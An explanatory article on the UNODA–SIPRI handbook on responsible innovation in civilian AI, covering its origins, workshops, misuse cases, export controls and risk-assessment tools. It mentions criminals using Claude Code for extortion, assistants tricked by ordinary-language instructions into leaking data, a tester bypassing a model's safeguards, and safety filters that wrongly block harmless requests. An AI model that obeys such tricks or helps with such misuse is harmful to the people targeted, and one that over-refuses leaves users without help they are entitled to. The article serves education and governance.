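# The UNODA–SIPRI Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security

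## How the handbook came to be written, 2020 to July 2025

The *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025) is a short guide for people who study, teach or build artificial intelligence for civilian purposes. In it, Vincent Boulanin, Charles Ovink and Jules Palayer explain how others could use this civilian work in ways that threaten peace, and what practitioners can do to prevent this while they are still doing the work. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) published the handbook in English on 31 July 2025, as No. 45 in its Occasional Papers series. The paperback, dated 31 December 2025, has 75 pages. The how-to chapter, *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), covers pages 43 to 63.

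UNODA is the part of the UN Secretariat that helps governments with disarmament and limiting the spread of weapons. It produced the handbook with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute founded in 1966 that uses open sources to study conflict, armaments and arms control. Boulanin directs SIPRI's programme on the governance of AI, Palayer is a researcher there, and Ovink is a political affairs officer at UNODA. In its project log, *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), UNODA describes the intended readers as students, educators who want course material, and anyone reading alone.

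### Terms

The vocabulary comes partly from arms control and partly from research policy. The same three authors, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, define much of it in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (hereafter "the 2025 SIPRI report"), which SIPRI published in November 2025 for people who work on AI governance.

Civilian AI is AI that people research, develop or sell for non-military purposes, though it may later be put to military use. An AI practitioner is anyone who researches, builds, deploys or teaches AI, including students. *AI risks for international peace and security*, an essay for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that people who treat civilian technology as a separate matter tend to overlook the ways it can go wrong.

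"Dual-use" has a narrow sense and a broad one. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Arms control and export control specialists still use it in roughly that way, for technology with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates about technology and society, it covers anything with a good (or at least harmless) intended purpose and a possible harmful one that its developers did not intend. The difference affects the scope of the handbook's subject, because the broad sense includes political manipulation and criminal hacking. For example, a voice-cloning program used to fake a politician's confession is dual-use only in the broad sense if it has no military use.

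Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology in a way its makers did not intend and would find harmful. Diversion is the transfer of a technology, or of knowledge about it, away from its intended users or purpose. The two often occur together. The armed group ISIS, for example, acquired recreational drones in Syria (diversion), then fitted them with weapons and used them in attacks (misuse). But a propagandist who makes fake footage with a public image generator misuses it without diversion, since the public was the intended user.

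Responsible innovation means identifying, weighing and reducing the possible harms of research or a product while people are still developing it. In the 2025 SIPRI report, Boulanin and colleagues cite René von Schomberg, who defines it as an open, interactive process in which innovators and the rest of society answer to each other for whether an innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable. In practice, they write, this means finding the risks and benefits of a piece of work, estimating how likely and how large they are, and using the results to limit or guide the design. They regard it as a method that can be carried out in more than one way.

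### From military AI to civilian AI

In 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, identified responsible research and innovation as a way for universities, companies and governments to reduce the risks of new technologies. On its page *Responsible innovation in AI for peace and security*, SIPRI cites this as background to the handbook project.

Two years later, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020) applied the idea to AI. It covered the humanitarian and strategic risks that may follow from the development, spread and military use of AI, a different subject from the handbook's despite the similar title. The three SIPRI researchers examined whether responsible innovation could serve the aims of arms control. They recommended that the arms control community engage universities and companies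 by building on existing responsible-AI initiatives and on the systems for complying with export controls. Export controls are state rules that require permission to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad.

In 2022, a pilot project funded by the Republic of Korea shifted the focus to civilian work and a younger audience. UNODA describes that year in *It’s a wrap! A year of responsible innovation in AI for disarmament* (2022). Postgraduates from several parts of the world attended a week of online workshops built around scenarios. They learned the basic concepts of disarmament, considered how AI could help or harm it, and discussed what individuals and organisations owe to the people their work affects. UNODA and SIPRI also published an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which many AI engineers read.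 In it, they argued that peace and security are a blind spot for the AI community. The two organisations also tested teaching materials with young practitioners and expanded the materials into factsheets, slide decks and animated presentations.

UNODA called responsible innovation an "upstream" contribution to disarmament. Arms control usually starts with a weapon or an item on a control list, but the pilot started with research, when there may be no weapon to control and the researcher is not thinking of making one.

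### What the European Union commissioned

Before the pilot year ended, the project gained a larger sponsor, the European Union. The EU's High Representative for foreign affairs proposed a three-year programme on 26 October 2022. On 18 November the Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from the member states, adopted it under the Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP) as *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/2269* (2022). The Decision, published in the EU's Official Journal on 21 November, sets a budget of 1,782,285.71 euros for the whole programme and gives no separate figure for the handbook. UNODA was to carry out the work with SIPRI's support, and the two organisations had to send the Council a joint progress report every quarter. The programme's other products were to include about ten podcasts, nine or ten blog posts and a public report, as well as the workshops and dialogues.

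The project document annexed to the Decision, *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022), served as the handbook's brief. It required the handbook to discuss why and how decisions about developing and releasing research raise or lower the risk of diversion and misuse. The handbook also had to introduce the relevant international law and export control obligations, along with the safety and security questions then under discussion in military and disarmament circles. Finally, it had to present example processes and tools, such as methods for assessing a technology's impact and templates for assessing risk. The finished handbook's stated objective follows the brief almost word for word, including the phrase "irresponsible actors" for people who might divert or misuse research.

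The drafters also explained why they thought the usual controls would work poorly for AI. Algorithms and data are intangible and change fast, which makes their transfer hard to control. Private companies lead the research and need to protect what they own. The people and equipment needed to repurpose AI are available all over the world. The Decision also refers to an EU strategy on illicit firearms, where "diversion" means guns passing out of legal possession. The diversion of an algorithm is harder to detect because copying it leaves the original in place, so an inspector can't discover the loss by counting, as they could with rifles in an armoury.

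If AI is that hard to control, the people who make it become more important. The drafters wrote that civilian AI practitioners were too often unaware of what the diversion and misuse of their work could do to peace and security, or hesitated to join arms control discussions. The programme was therefore aimed at educators, students and industry, but the drafters called students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) central to any effective effort. Students are still learning about AI in a classroom, where a teacher can raise these risks, and some of them will go on to shape the field. Educators were included because a lecturer who adopts the material can teach it every year, while a workshop reaches a couple of dozen people once.

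The argument is reasonable, though the drafters supported it mainly by citing earlier work by SIPRI and UNODA themselves. It also doesn't settle how much a junior engineer can change in a company where somebody else decides what to release. The drafters seem to accept part of this objection. In the 2025 SIPRI report, Boulanin and colleagues conclude that self-governance within the AI community will not be enough and that governments have to set minimum standards for everyone.

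The project could not supply such standards. Under Article 1(3) of the Decision, its activities "are not intended to establish any new standards, principles or regulation" or to enter areas that belong to the member states. The project document contains the same limit. The project could instead widen existing civilian work on responsible innovation to cover risks to peace, and teach practitioners about efforts already under way between governments. The handbook can therefore describe existing legal duties or recommend practices, but it creates no obligations of its own.

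### Trying out the material, 2023 to 2025

The project document called for using early teaching material in the workshops and using the workshops to improve the material. UNODA dates this work from early 2023, and its page *Responsible AI and peace and security* lists five SIPRI–UNODA teaching modules that follow much the same order as the handbook's brief. They begin with AI and peace and security, then cover how governments and others govern technology, and end with example standards, tools and practices.

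Boulanin and colleagues count five in-person workshops for graduate students. UNODA logged four student workshops and a meeting in New York, which is presumably the fifth.

| Date | Place | Host or partner | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 November 2023 | Malmö | Malmö University and Umeå University | 24 from 17 countries |
| 14–15 February 2024 | Tallinn | Tallinn University of Technology | 18 from 13 countries |
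| 6–7 June 2024 | Lisbon | Instituto Superior Técnico, University of Lisbon | 18 from 11 countries |
| 20–21 November 2024 | Brussels | AI Experience Centre, Vrije Universiteit Brussel | No figure in UNODA's log |
| 8–9 May 2025 | New York | New York University | No figure in UNODA's log |

The student workshops lasted two days each. In Tallinn, participants attended seminars, answered live polls, worked through scenarios as attackers or defenders, and wrote risk assessments. For Brussels, UNODA and SIPRI invited master's and doctoral students in AI, robotics and related subjects, paid for their travel, and required no prior knowledge of ethics or security. They said they would select applicants for motivation and for diversity of region, gender, discipline and career plans.

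The mix of nationalities was wide for such small groups. Students came to Tallinn from China, Egypt, India, Iran and Singapore, among other countries, and to Lisbon from Brazil, Mexico, Syria and Viet Nam. The regional spread was still narrower than planned. The project document called for each regional workshop to pair a university in the EU with a prominent one elsewhere, so that the series would cover Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and North America. All four student workshops were held in European cities with European partners, and Egypt is the only African country that UNODA names among the participants' countries for the first three.

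On the first day of the New York meeting, AI researchers, educators and students discussed how to cover dual-use and other risks in STEM courses and compared ways of teaching them. On the second day they met people working in policy, including Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, and Maritza Chan Valverde, who chaired the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The meeting appears to have been the international workshop that the project document had scheduled for the end of the series, where educators and students were to refine the material and plan how to distribute it. The handbook came out twelve weeks later, which left limited time for rewriting.

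Alongside the workshops, the authors held seven dialogues among experts from different sectors, two public panel discussions, six closed roundtables with companies and four roundtables with STEM professors and other faculty. In the first dialogue in UNODA's log, in September 2023, 15 AI experts discussed which research trends might create risks. A public event in May 2024 covered what AI developers could learn from biotechnology, a field with longer experience of dual-use research. The faculty roundtable in Lisbon, held the day before the student workshop there, was about including peace and security in the training of AI practitioners.

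An advisory board of six, mostly professors of robotics or computer science, gave guidance throughout. UNODA's project page, *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, describes the board as purely consultative. Its members included Frank Dignum of Umeå University and Ludovic Righetti and Julia Stoyanovich of New York University. Both universities helped host the meetings.

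According to the 2025 SIPRI report, more than 200 experts from universities, industry, governments and international organisations contributed to the project. That number covers three years of activity and every product, so it does not show how many people read or commented on drafts of the handbook. The experts did not endorse the results, and Boulanin and colleagues state that the report's findings are their own.

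It is harder to establish whether the teaching worked. The project document promised surveys before and after the activities to demonstrate their short- and long-term value. UNODA and SIPRI appear to have published no results. There are none in UNODA's log or, as of June 2026, in its list of project resources. Any results may have gone to the Council in the quarterly reports.

The 2025 SIPRI report describes its evidence from the student workshops, and from interviews with small and medium-sized companies, as anecdotal. This evidence suggested that understanding of how AI can endanger peace was superficial and uneven, and that students often lacked the vocabulary to connect their own work with the subject. Their classmates probably knew even less, since the participants had applied to attend a workshop on it. The evidence supports the case for teaching the subject, but it does not show how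 much the participants had learned by the end of the second day.

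## How civilian AI can be misused, and what international law covers

Much of the vocabulary the workshop students lacked describes how civilian work can cause harm. In the 2025 SIPRI report, Boulanin and colleagues sort the risks by cause into misuse, accidents and structural risks, using a distinction Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe drew in 2019. Misuse is deliberate, while accidents happen without anyone intending harm, when a system fails or when it works exactly as designed but has a bad side effect. Structural risks come from the progress of AI as a whole, which can upset economies and the balance of power between states even if no particular system fails or is misused.

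Accidents with civilian AI seldom threaten peace directly. Boulanin and colleagues worry more about errors that accumulate. If chatbots fill the internet with inaccuracies and people stop trusting official information, a government facing a crippling cyberattack would find it harder to calm the public, and calls to retaliate against a suspected state could grow. They also classify very capable AI escaping human control as an accident, though they describe this scenario as highly contested. Their examples of structural risks include mass unemployment leading to unrest, people losing their judgement by relying on machines, and conflict over the water and minerals that AI consumes.

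The handbook concentrates on misuse, together with diversion, because it was commissioned to do so. In its project document, the Council of the European Union singled out this pathway as deserving more attention and as one that existing diplomacy might not be able to handle. Ovink, in *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, likewise calls misuse the most critical of the three pathways. Experts agree that misuse happens, though they disagree about how bad it will get. They dispute whether many of the accidental and structural scenarios will occur at all. The focus is probably also practical, since a doctoral student can decide what to publish or build into a program but can do very little about a structural risk such as unemployment.

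### Cases of misuse

Days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an AI-generated audio clip appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a pro-European party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. It surfaced just after the official silent period began, when parties are meant to stop discussing the election in the media. Šimečka quickly denied that it was real, but the clip went viral and his party lost to that of Robert Fico, who was friendlier to Russia. The case is good evidence that a fake is easy to make and to time, but weak evidence that fakes decide elections, because researchers still dispute whether the clip affected the result. Nobody has firmly established that Russia helped to make it. Boulanin and colleagues add that AI did not seem to have a dramatic effect on the many elections of 2024, partly because companies and governments had prepared for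 it.

The second case is a crime committed for money. In August 2025 Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that criminals used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal personal data and extort the owners. Anthropic counted at least 17 targets, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminals used Claude to choose which data to take, set the ransom and write the threatening notes. Boulanin and colleagues call this ransomware, though the criminals threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims out of it. The connection with international peace is indirect. Boulanin and colleagues are concerned that people could run such an operation without the technical skill and staff it used to require, and a government or an armed group could do the same.

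The handbook's example of physical harm involves DJI, the Chinese market leader in commercial drones. DJI has publicly opposed any use of its products as weapons, yet armed forces have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. Drones sold for farming or photography increasingly come with AI that can steer them or track a person. But soldiers can also fly drones by hand, so this is a clearer example of a product being diverted than of AI being misused. Righetti and Boulanin (2025), in *Navigating the Dual-Use Dilemma*, attribute the Ukrainians' success to cheap drones, spare parts, 3D printers and freely available software. They think open robotics research is more likely to lead to harm than nuclear or biological research, because a home-made robotic weapon takes far fewer resources.

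People disagree about whether the Ukrainians misused the drones. DJI objects to what they did, but many Europeans admire it. According to the 2025 SIPRI report, the war made several European countries less worried about turning civilian technology into weapons. Research funding may change too. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in SIPRI's *The Militarization of Technology*, report that in July 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing the EU's next research programme, for 2028 to 2034, to support dual-use work. The EU also funded the handbook, which teaches students to watch for military uses. If the proposal is adopted, those students could later apply for EU grants for dual-use research.

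### Why AI differs from a pick-up truck

Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that people can use almost anything for violence. Toyota had a problem much like DJI's ten years earlier, when ISIS started using its pick-up trucks. But the handbook gives three reasons for treating AI differently.

AI makes sophisticated attacks easier. Almost anyone with time and ill will can now make a fake like the Slovak one, and an attacker who cannot program can sometimes use instructions in ordinary language to trick an AI assistant into leaking private information. AI also lets the same people produce more propaganda or gather more information about possible targets.

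Finally, AI may make new kinds of harm possible. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes one example. The researchers worked with a small US company that uses machine learning to look for medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, the researchers took a model that normally avoids toxic molecules and had it look for them instead. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including some known chemical warfare agents.

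The researchers made none of these substances. The 40,000 are a program's predictions, and the experiment did not show how many would be as poisonous as predicted or how many a chemist could produce. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still need ingredients, equipment and skill. More important for the handbook, the researchers wrote that they had worked in the field for years without thinking of such misuse until the invitation.

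### What the experts feared most

Boulanin and colleagues asked invited experts from government, universities, civil society and industry to rate from 0 to 5 how concerned they were about the use of AI for three kinds of attack. Nobody answered 0 or 1.

| Use of AI for | Score 5 | Score 4 | Score 3 | Score 2 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political purposes | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
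| Physical attacks | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 14 |

Politics clearly ranked highest, but the question combined surveillance, deception and persuasion, so a person worried about any one of them had a reason to score it high. Counting only the top score also understates the group's concern about physical attacks, which 10 of the 14 scored 4 or 5. Nine of 14 respondents said generative AI had introduced new kinds of threats in the digital domain, 8 of 15 said so for politics, and 3 of 11 said so for the physical domain.

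A poll of 15 people can show very little, since each person accounts for nearly seven percentage points. The authors also chose whom to invite. The results show what one group of specialists feared at the time, and other specialists might have ranked the dangers differently. Boulanin and colleagues noticed this kind of bias in the discussion afterwards. The AI experts stressed what the new systems could do, while experts on a particular threat compared AI with earlier technology and tended to find the difference smaller.

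### The dispute over biological weapons

AI researchers and biosecurity experts also disagree about whether AI could help somebody make a biological weapon. AI researchers are typically very worried, because a chatbot can explain things that once took years of study. Biosecurity experts reply that an attacker also needs intent, money and practical ability, and that states with past weapons programmes found biological weapons neither easy nor cheap to produce. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts to use biological agents still failed.

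An early test supported the biosecurity experts' view. In a 2024 study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan a hypothetical attack with or without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. But the study didn't test laboratory work, where the biosecurity experts expect most attackers to fail.

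In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues directly tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone on tasks that resemble parts of working with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could be due to chance.

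This is stronger evidence than an opinion poll, and it supports the biosecurity experts on novices using the models of mid-2025. It does not settle the question for people with some training, or for the much more capable models of late 2026. Developers have acted on the more worried view. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. A company deciding whether to release a model may reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientist would need to conclude that an effect exists.

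### Whom the law of war and the weapons treaties bind

Most of the international law that bears on such cases binds governments, and it reaches an AI practitioner only indirectly.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants and to refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. It binds armed groups as well as states, and courts can punish individuals for war crimes. The same rules apply wherever a weapon came from, so a soldier who drops a grenade from a hobby drone must follow them just as a bomber crew must. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This duty falls on the state, so a company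 that sold the drone for civilian use does not have to carry out a review.

This body of law applies only in armed conflict, so it covers neither the Slovak clip nor the extortion with Claude. National criminal and electoral law covers such acts. If a foreign government had made the clip, it might also have broken the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but somebody would first have to prove who made it.

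The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also apply in peacetime. Both define what they forbid largely by purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine, for example, but not to make a weapon. This wording also covers weapons developed with new technology, so a nerve agent is illegal whether a chemist or a program designed it. Both treaties require governments to prohibit the same conduct by people under their jurisdiction, so a researcher who breaks the rules can be prosecuted in a national court. Only the chemical convention has an inspectorate to check compliance. Neither treaty requires the maker of a civilian drug-discovery model to assess beforehand what else it could design.

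### A gap between the diplomatic forums

Boulanin and colleagues argue that diplomats have divided their discussions of AI in a way that leaves out the misuse of civilian AI. Under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), states discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023, and General Assembly resolution 79/239 both concern military uses of AI. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Paoli, 2025) cites the resolution as a recent addition to a crowded field. The Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, deals with civilian technology, and its negotiators left out military uses. Ovink points to a similar exclusion in the EU's AI Act.

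The talks continued along these lines in 2026. At the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons was due to report to a review conference in November. The General Assembly had similarly limited the UN's new scientific panel on AI to the non-military domain in August 2025. Boulanin and colleagues still recommended in November 2025 that the panel keep peace and security as a standing item on its agenda. The panel could still examine the misuse of civilian AI, provided its members don't treat every question about weapons as a military one.

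Members of the chemical and biological weapons conventions have already begun to discuss AI with experts and industry. The G7 group of large economies has also asked developers, through a voluntary code of conduct, to identify and reduce risks, including the risk of helping someone build such weapons. But governments have no forum where they consider the political, digital and physical dangers of civilian AI together. Responsibility is also divided within governments, where an economy ministry may promote responsible AI while a cybersecurity agency and a foreign ministry each handle some kinds of misuse.

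### Export controls

Export controls are the part of this law that AI practitioners are most likely to encounter at work. Governments coordinate them through four groups of supplier states. The most relevant to AI is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on lists of military and dual-use items. The arrangement is not a treaty, and its lists bind exporters only once a government writes them into its own law, which applies to universities as well as companies.

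As Bromley and Maletta explain, the lists cover software and "technology", a term that includes technical data, knowledge and technical assistance. An engineer can therefore export something by emailing a file or advising a colleague abroad. Members can also apply "catch-all" controls to unlisted items, for example when an exporter learns that the items are meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

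Bromley and Maletta give the example of facial recognition. The Wassenaar lists have no category for it, so a program that a shop uses to recognise customers is usually not covered. A version developed specially for a listed weapon could need an export licence, as could an ordinary version if the buyer wants it for an army under embargo. Adding a category would require the consent of all 42 members, including Russia, which has reportedly blocked controls on some emerging technologies. Members also hesitate to list anything in wide commercial use, which includes much civilian AI, because they fear disrupting legitimate trade.

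Researchers usually benefit from two exemptions in the Wassenaar rules on technology. One is for information already in the public domain. The other is for basic scientific research, which means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not directed at a specific practical aim. A paper on the mathematics of learning would normally qualify, but an unpublished method for steering a swarm of drones might not, because it has a practical aim and is not yet public. In some EU countries, publishing a listed technology for the first time may require permission. The exemptions protect open science, but they also mean that export controls do little to prevent the misuse of research that is already public.

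States disagree about whether it counts as an export when a customer abroad uses a program on the supplier's cloud server without downloading it, and about which act would need a licence.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government took a very broad view of that question on 12 June 2026. In a letter, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein describes this as the first enforcement of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

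The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow weakness and a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

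The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on a rule that treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, and on a power to impose a licence requirement by letter. These rules would fit the release of a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. They fit remote use less well, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules a strained fit, partly because a model's future answers do not exist yet. It also notes that in May 2025 the administration rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

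The case is a partial exception to the project document's claim that the transfer of algorithms is hard to control. The government could stop access within hours because one company held the models on its own servers, but it could not have done so for a model that people had already downloaded. The case also shows that a civilian developer can come under export controls without having a military customer or sending anyone a file.

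*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) says that the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most advanced models in early August but declined to publish it. Without a published standard, a developer cannot reliably tell in advance what would bring another letter.

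## The handbook's practical steps for AI practitioners

Existing law seldom requires makers of civilian AI systems to consider misuse in advance, so the handbook teaches a method from ordinary risk management that practitioners can apply to their own work. The UNODA–SIPRI teaching slides divide it into three steps: mapping what could go wrong, judging whether the risk is tolerable, and choosing what to do about it. Practitioners should start during research and repeat the steps through development and release, because a change in the system or its users can create a harm that nobody had considered.

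### From a possible harm to a decision

The slides list several techniques for finding possible harms. A fault tree starts with a harmful event and works back through what would have to happen first, while an event tree starts with one action and follows its possible results. In a fishbone diagram, a team sorts possible causes along branches. In the Delphi technique, experts answer the same questions separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Practitioners can also use red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. The slides recommend bringing in outsiders such as users, ethicists and lawmakers, who may think of harms that engineers miss.

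The next step is to estimate the size of each risk. The slides define risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. They also give a formula common in disaster planning, hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability, which treats a danger separately from who is exposed to it and how well they can withstand it. The longer formula can help practitioners find remedies that don't require changing the AI system. For example, a bank that stops accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity makes its customers less vulnerable to voice-cloning programs.

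The likelihood of misuse depends largely on what an attacker would need. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, note that a theoretical paper takes more effort to misuse than a finished software package, and that research on drone swarms offers attackers more than research on surgical robots. To judge severity, they consider who or what the misuse would affect, how widely and how often, and whether it would cause harm directly or through a chain of later events.

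A practitioner can then accept the risk, avoid it by stopping the work or not publishing it, reduce it, or transfer it. The slides describe acceptance as unlikely for risks to peace and security. Transferring a risk here means only alerting colleagues or a government, so the danger remains until they act, whereas a company that transfers a risk to an insurer no longer bears the cost.

Righetti and Boulanin also advise practitioners to weigh the risk of the work against its benefits. They accept that this judgment is partly subjective, since an academic, a company and a likely victim may see the same project differently. They therefore recommend including people with different views and letting outsiders see the reasons for the decision.

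### Six properties, and a conflict between two of them

The handbook lists six properties of responsible AI, which Boulanin and colleagues reproduce in the 2025 SIPRI report. A safe system performs as intended, and its design limits the chance and the consequences of failure. A secure system is hard to attack or misuse. A legal system complies with the law and allows its users to comply too. An ethical system's goals and behaviour fit human values and ethical standards. A trustworthy system, in a narrower sense than the everyday one, produces accurate and predictable outputs. A socially desirable and sustainable system meets a need of society without using too much of the finite resources that society depends on.

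The list does not rank the properties, and practitioners sometimes have to trade one for another. Companies make chatbots more secure with filters that stop harmful answers, but according to Boulanin and colleagues, these filters commonly block harmless requests because they overreact to certain words. A nurse who asks which dose of a drug is lethal may get no answer. The filter then makes the system more secure but less socially desirable, and the designer has to decide how many harmless requests it may block for each harmful one it stops.

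### The tools

The project document for the Council of the European Union called for risk templates and named two existing methods the project could build on: IEEE 7010, a recommended practice from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), which an expert group prepared for the European Commission. The 2025 SIPRI report adds the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The project document also listed design, publishing and customer checks as podcast themes.

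| Tool | What the practitioner does | When |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7010 | Identifies the people affected, chooses indicators of their well-being, collects data and uses it to improve the system | From early design and throughout use |
| ALTAI | Answers a questionnaire on seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability | During development and before release |
| NIST framework | Assigns responsibility, describes how people will use the system, measures the risks and acts on them | Throughout the system's life |
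| Risk template | Records each harm with its likelihood, severity, remedy and the person responsible | From the first plan, with updates after each change |
| Risk reduction by design | Builds limits into the data, software or hardware | During development |
| Responsible publishing | Decides what to publish, in how much detail and for whom | Before submitting a paper or uploading code |
| Customer checks | Finds out who wants the system and why, then watches for misuse | Before giving access and afterwards |

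All three published frameworks are voluntary, and none focuses on international security. IEEE 7010, for example, is about human well-being, with indicators for areas such as health, work and community. A practitioner using it for the handbook's purposes would therefore need to add questions about armed groups, foreign interference and weapons.

Design measures work best when the maker can predict the dangerous use. Boulanin and colleagues give the examples of removing sensitive information from training data and geo-fencing, which prevents a drone from flying into protected areas. Boston Dynamics, a US company that makes robot dogs, developed its own methods to detect when somebody arms one, fires a weapon from it or takes it near gunfire.

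Academics who want to publish responsibly have options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. They can ask peer reviewers or the university's ethics board about possible misuse, leave out dangerous details, release a less capable version, or make sure their research partners will not pass on sensitive material. Urbina and colleagues, who had a drug-discovery model propose toxic molecules, published the general logic of their experiment without the full details. In biology and medicine, the websites bioRxiv and medRxiv screen papers for risks to health and biosecurity before posting them. Righetti and Boulanin found no similar screening of robotics papers.

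Companies that make synthetic genes commonly apply the "know your customer" principle by asking buyers to identify themselves and say how they plan to use the product. AI companies can similarly ask for an email address or official identification, restrict access to authorised users or certain places, limit the number of requests, and monitor use. They can also deny software updates to customers who break the rules. A graduate student can adopt some of these measures but probably doesn't have the staff to monitor use.

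### Students as attackers and defenders

Doctoral students told Boulanin and colleagues that it takes quite some imagination to see how their research could cause harm. The workshops in Tallinn and Lisbon let them practice this through what UNODA calls red-teaming and blue-teaming exercises. A red team plays the attacker in a scenario, and its ideas show what could go wrong. A blue team plays the defender and has to find measures that would prevent it.

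Teachers can run simpler versions of this in class. In the exercises on the slides, groups of four or five students spend fifteen minutes finding examples of how AI could undermine peace. Students also consider what makes their own field easy or difficult to misuse, and whether the risk comes from how people develop the technology or how they distribute it. These exercises probably work better for technical weaknesses than for politics, since few computer science students know how a militia or a propaganda office chooses its methods.

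### An example: releasing a voice-cloning model

The following case and its scores are hypothetical and do not come from the handbook. A graduate student has built a model that can copy a person's voice from a short recording. She wants to help people who are losing their speech to illness, and she plans to put the code and model weights online for anyone to download.

She begins by asking a speech therapist, a bank's fraud investigator and an election official what could go wrong. They suggest fraudsters imitating relatives on the phone, a fake recording of a politician like the one in Slovakia, and a fake threat from a military leader during a crisis. She then draws an event tree for the political case, in which somebody downloads the model, finds a recording of the politician, makes a convincing clip and spreads it before anyone can disprove it. She might be able to intervene at each stage.

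Next, she scores likelihood and severity from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiplies them, following an example matrix from Righetti and Boulanin. She does this once for an open release and once for a version that only verified clinics and researchers can use through her university's server.

| Possible misuse | Open release (likelihood × severity) | Restricted access (likelihood × severity) |
|---|---|---|
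| Fraud with a relative's voice | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Fake recording of a politician before an election | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Fake threat from a military leader in a crisis | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

Based on the scores, she restricts access to the model and changes its design. Before the system copies a voice, the speaker must read out a randomly chosen sentence, which makes it harder to clone somebody from a recording found online. The system also adds an inaudible mark to its output so that others can identify it as artificial. Both measures work only if she keeps the model on the server, because anyone with the code and weights could remove them. She publishes a paper with her results, tells the university's ethics board about the remaining risk, and plans to review the usage records after three months. If she later adds a language or makes the model work with shorter recordings,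 she will repeat the steps.

The numbers are less exact than they look, because a likelihood of 3 does not mean "three times as likely as 1". If "high" stands for one chance in two and "low" for one in a hundred, restricting access has made fraud fifty times less likely, but its score has only dropped from 6 to 2. The fake military threat was already at the bottom of the likelihood scale, so its score has not changed even though access is now harder. Fraud and election interference both start at 6, which hides the difference between a frequent harm to individuals and a rarer one to a whole country.

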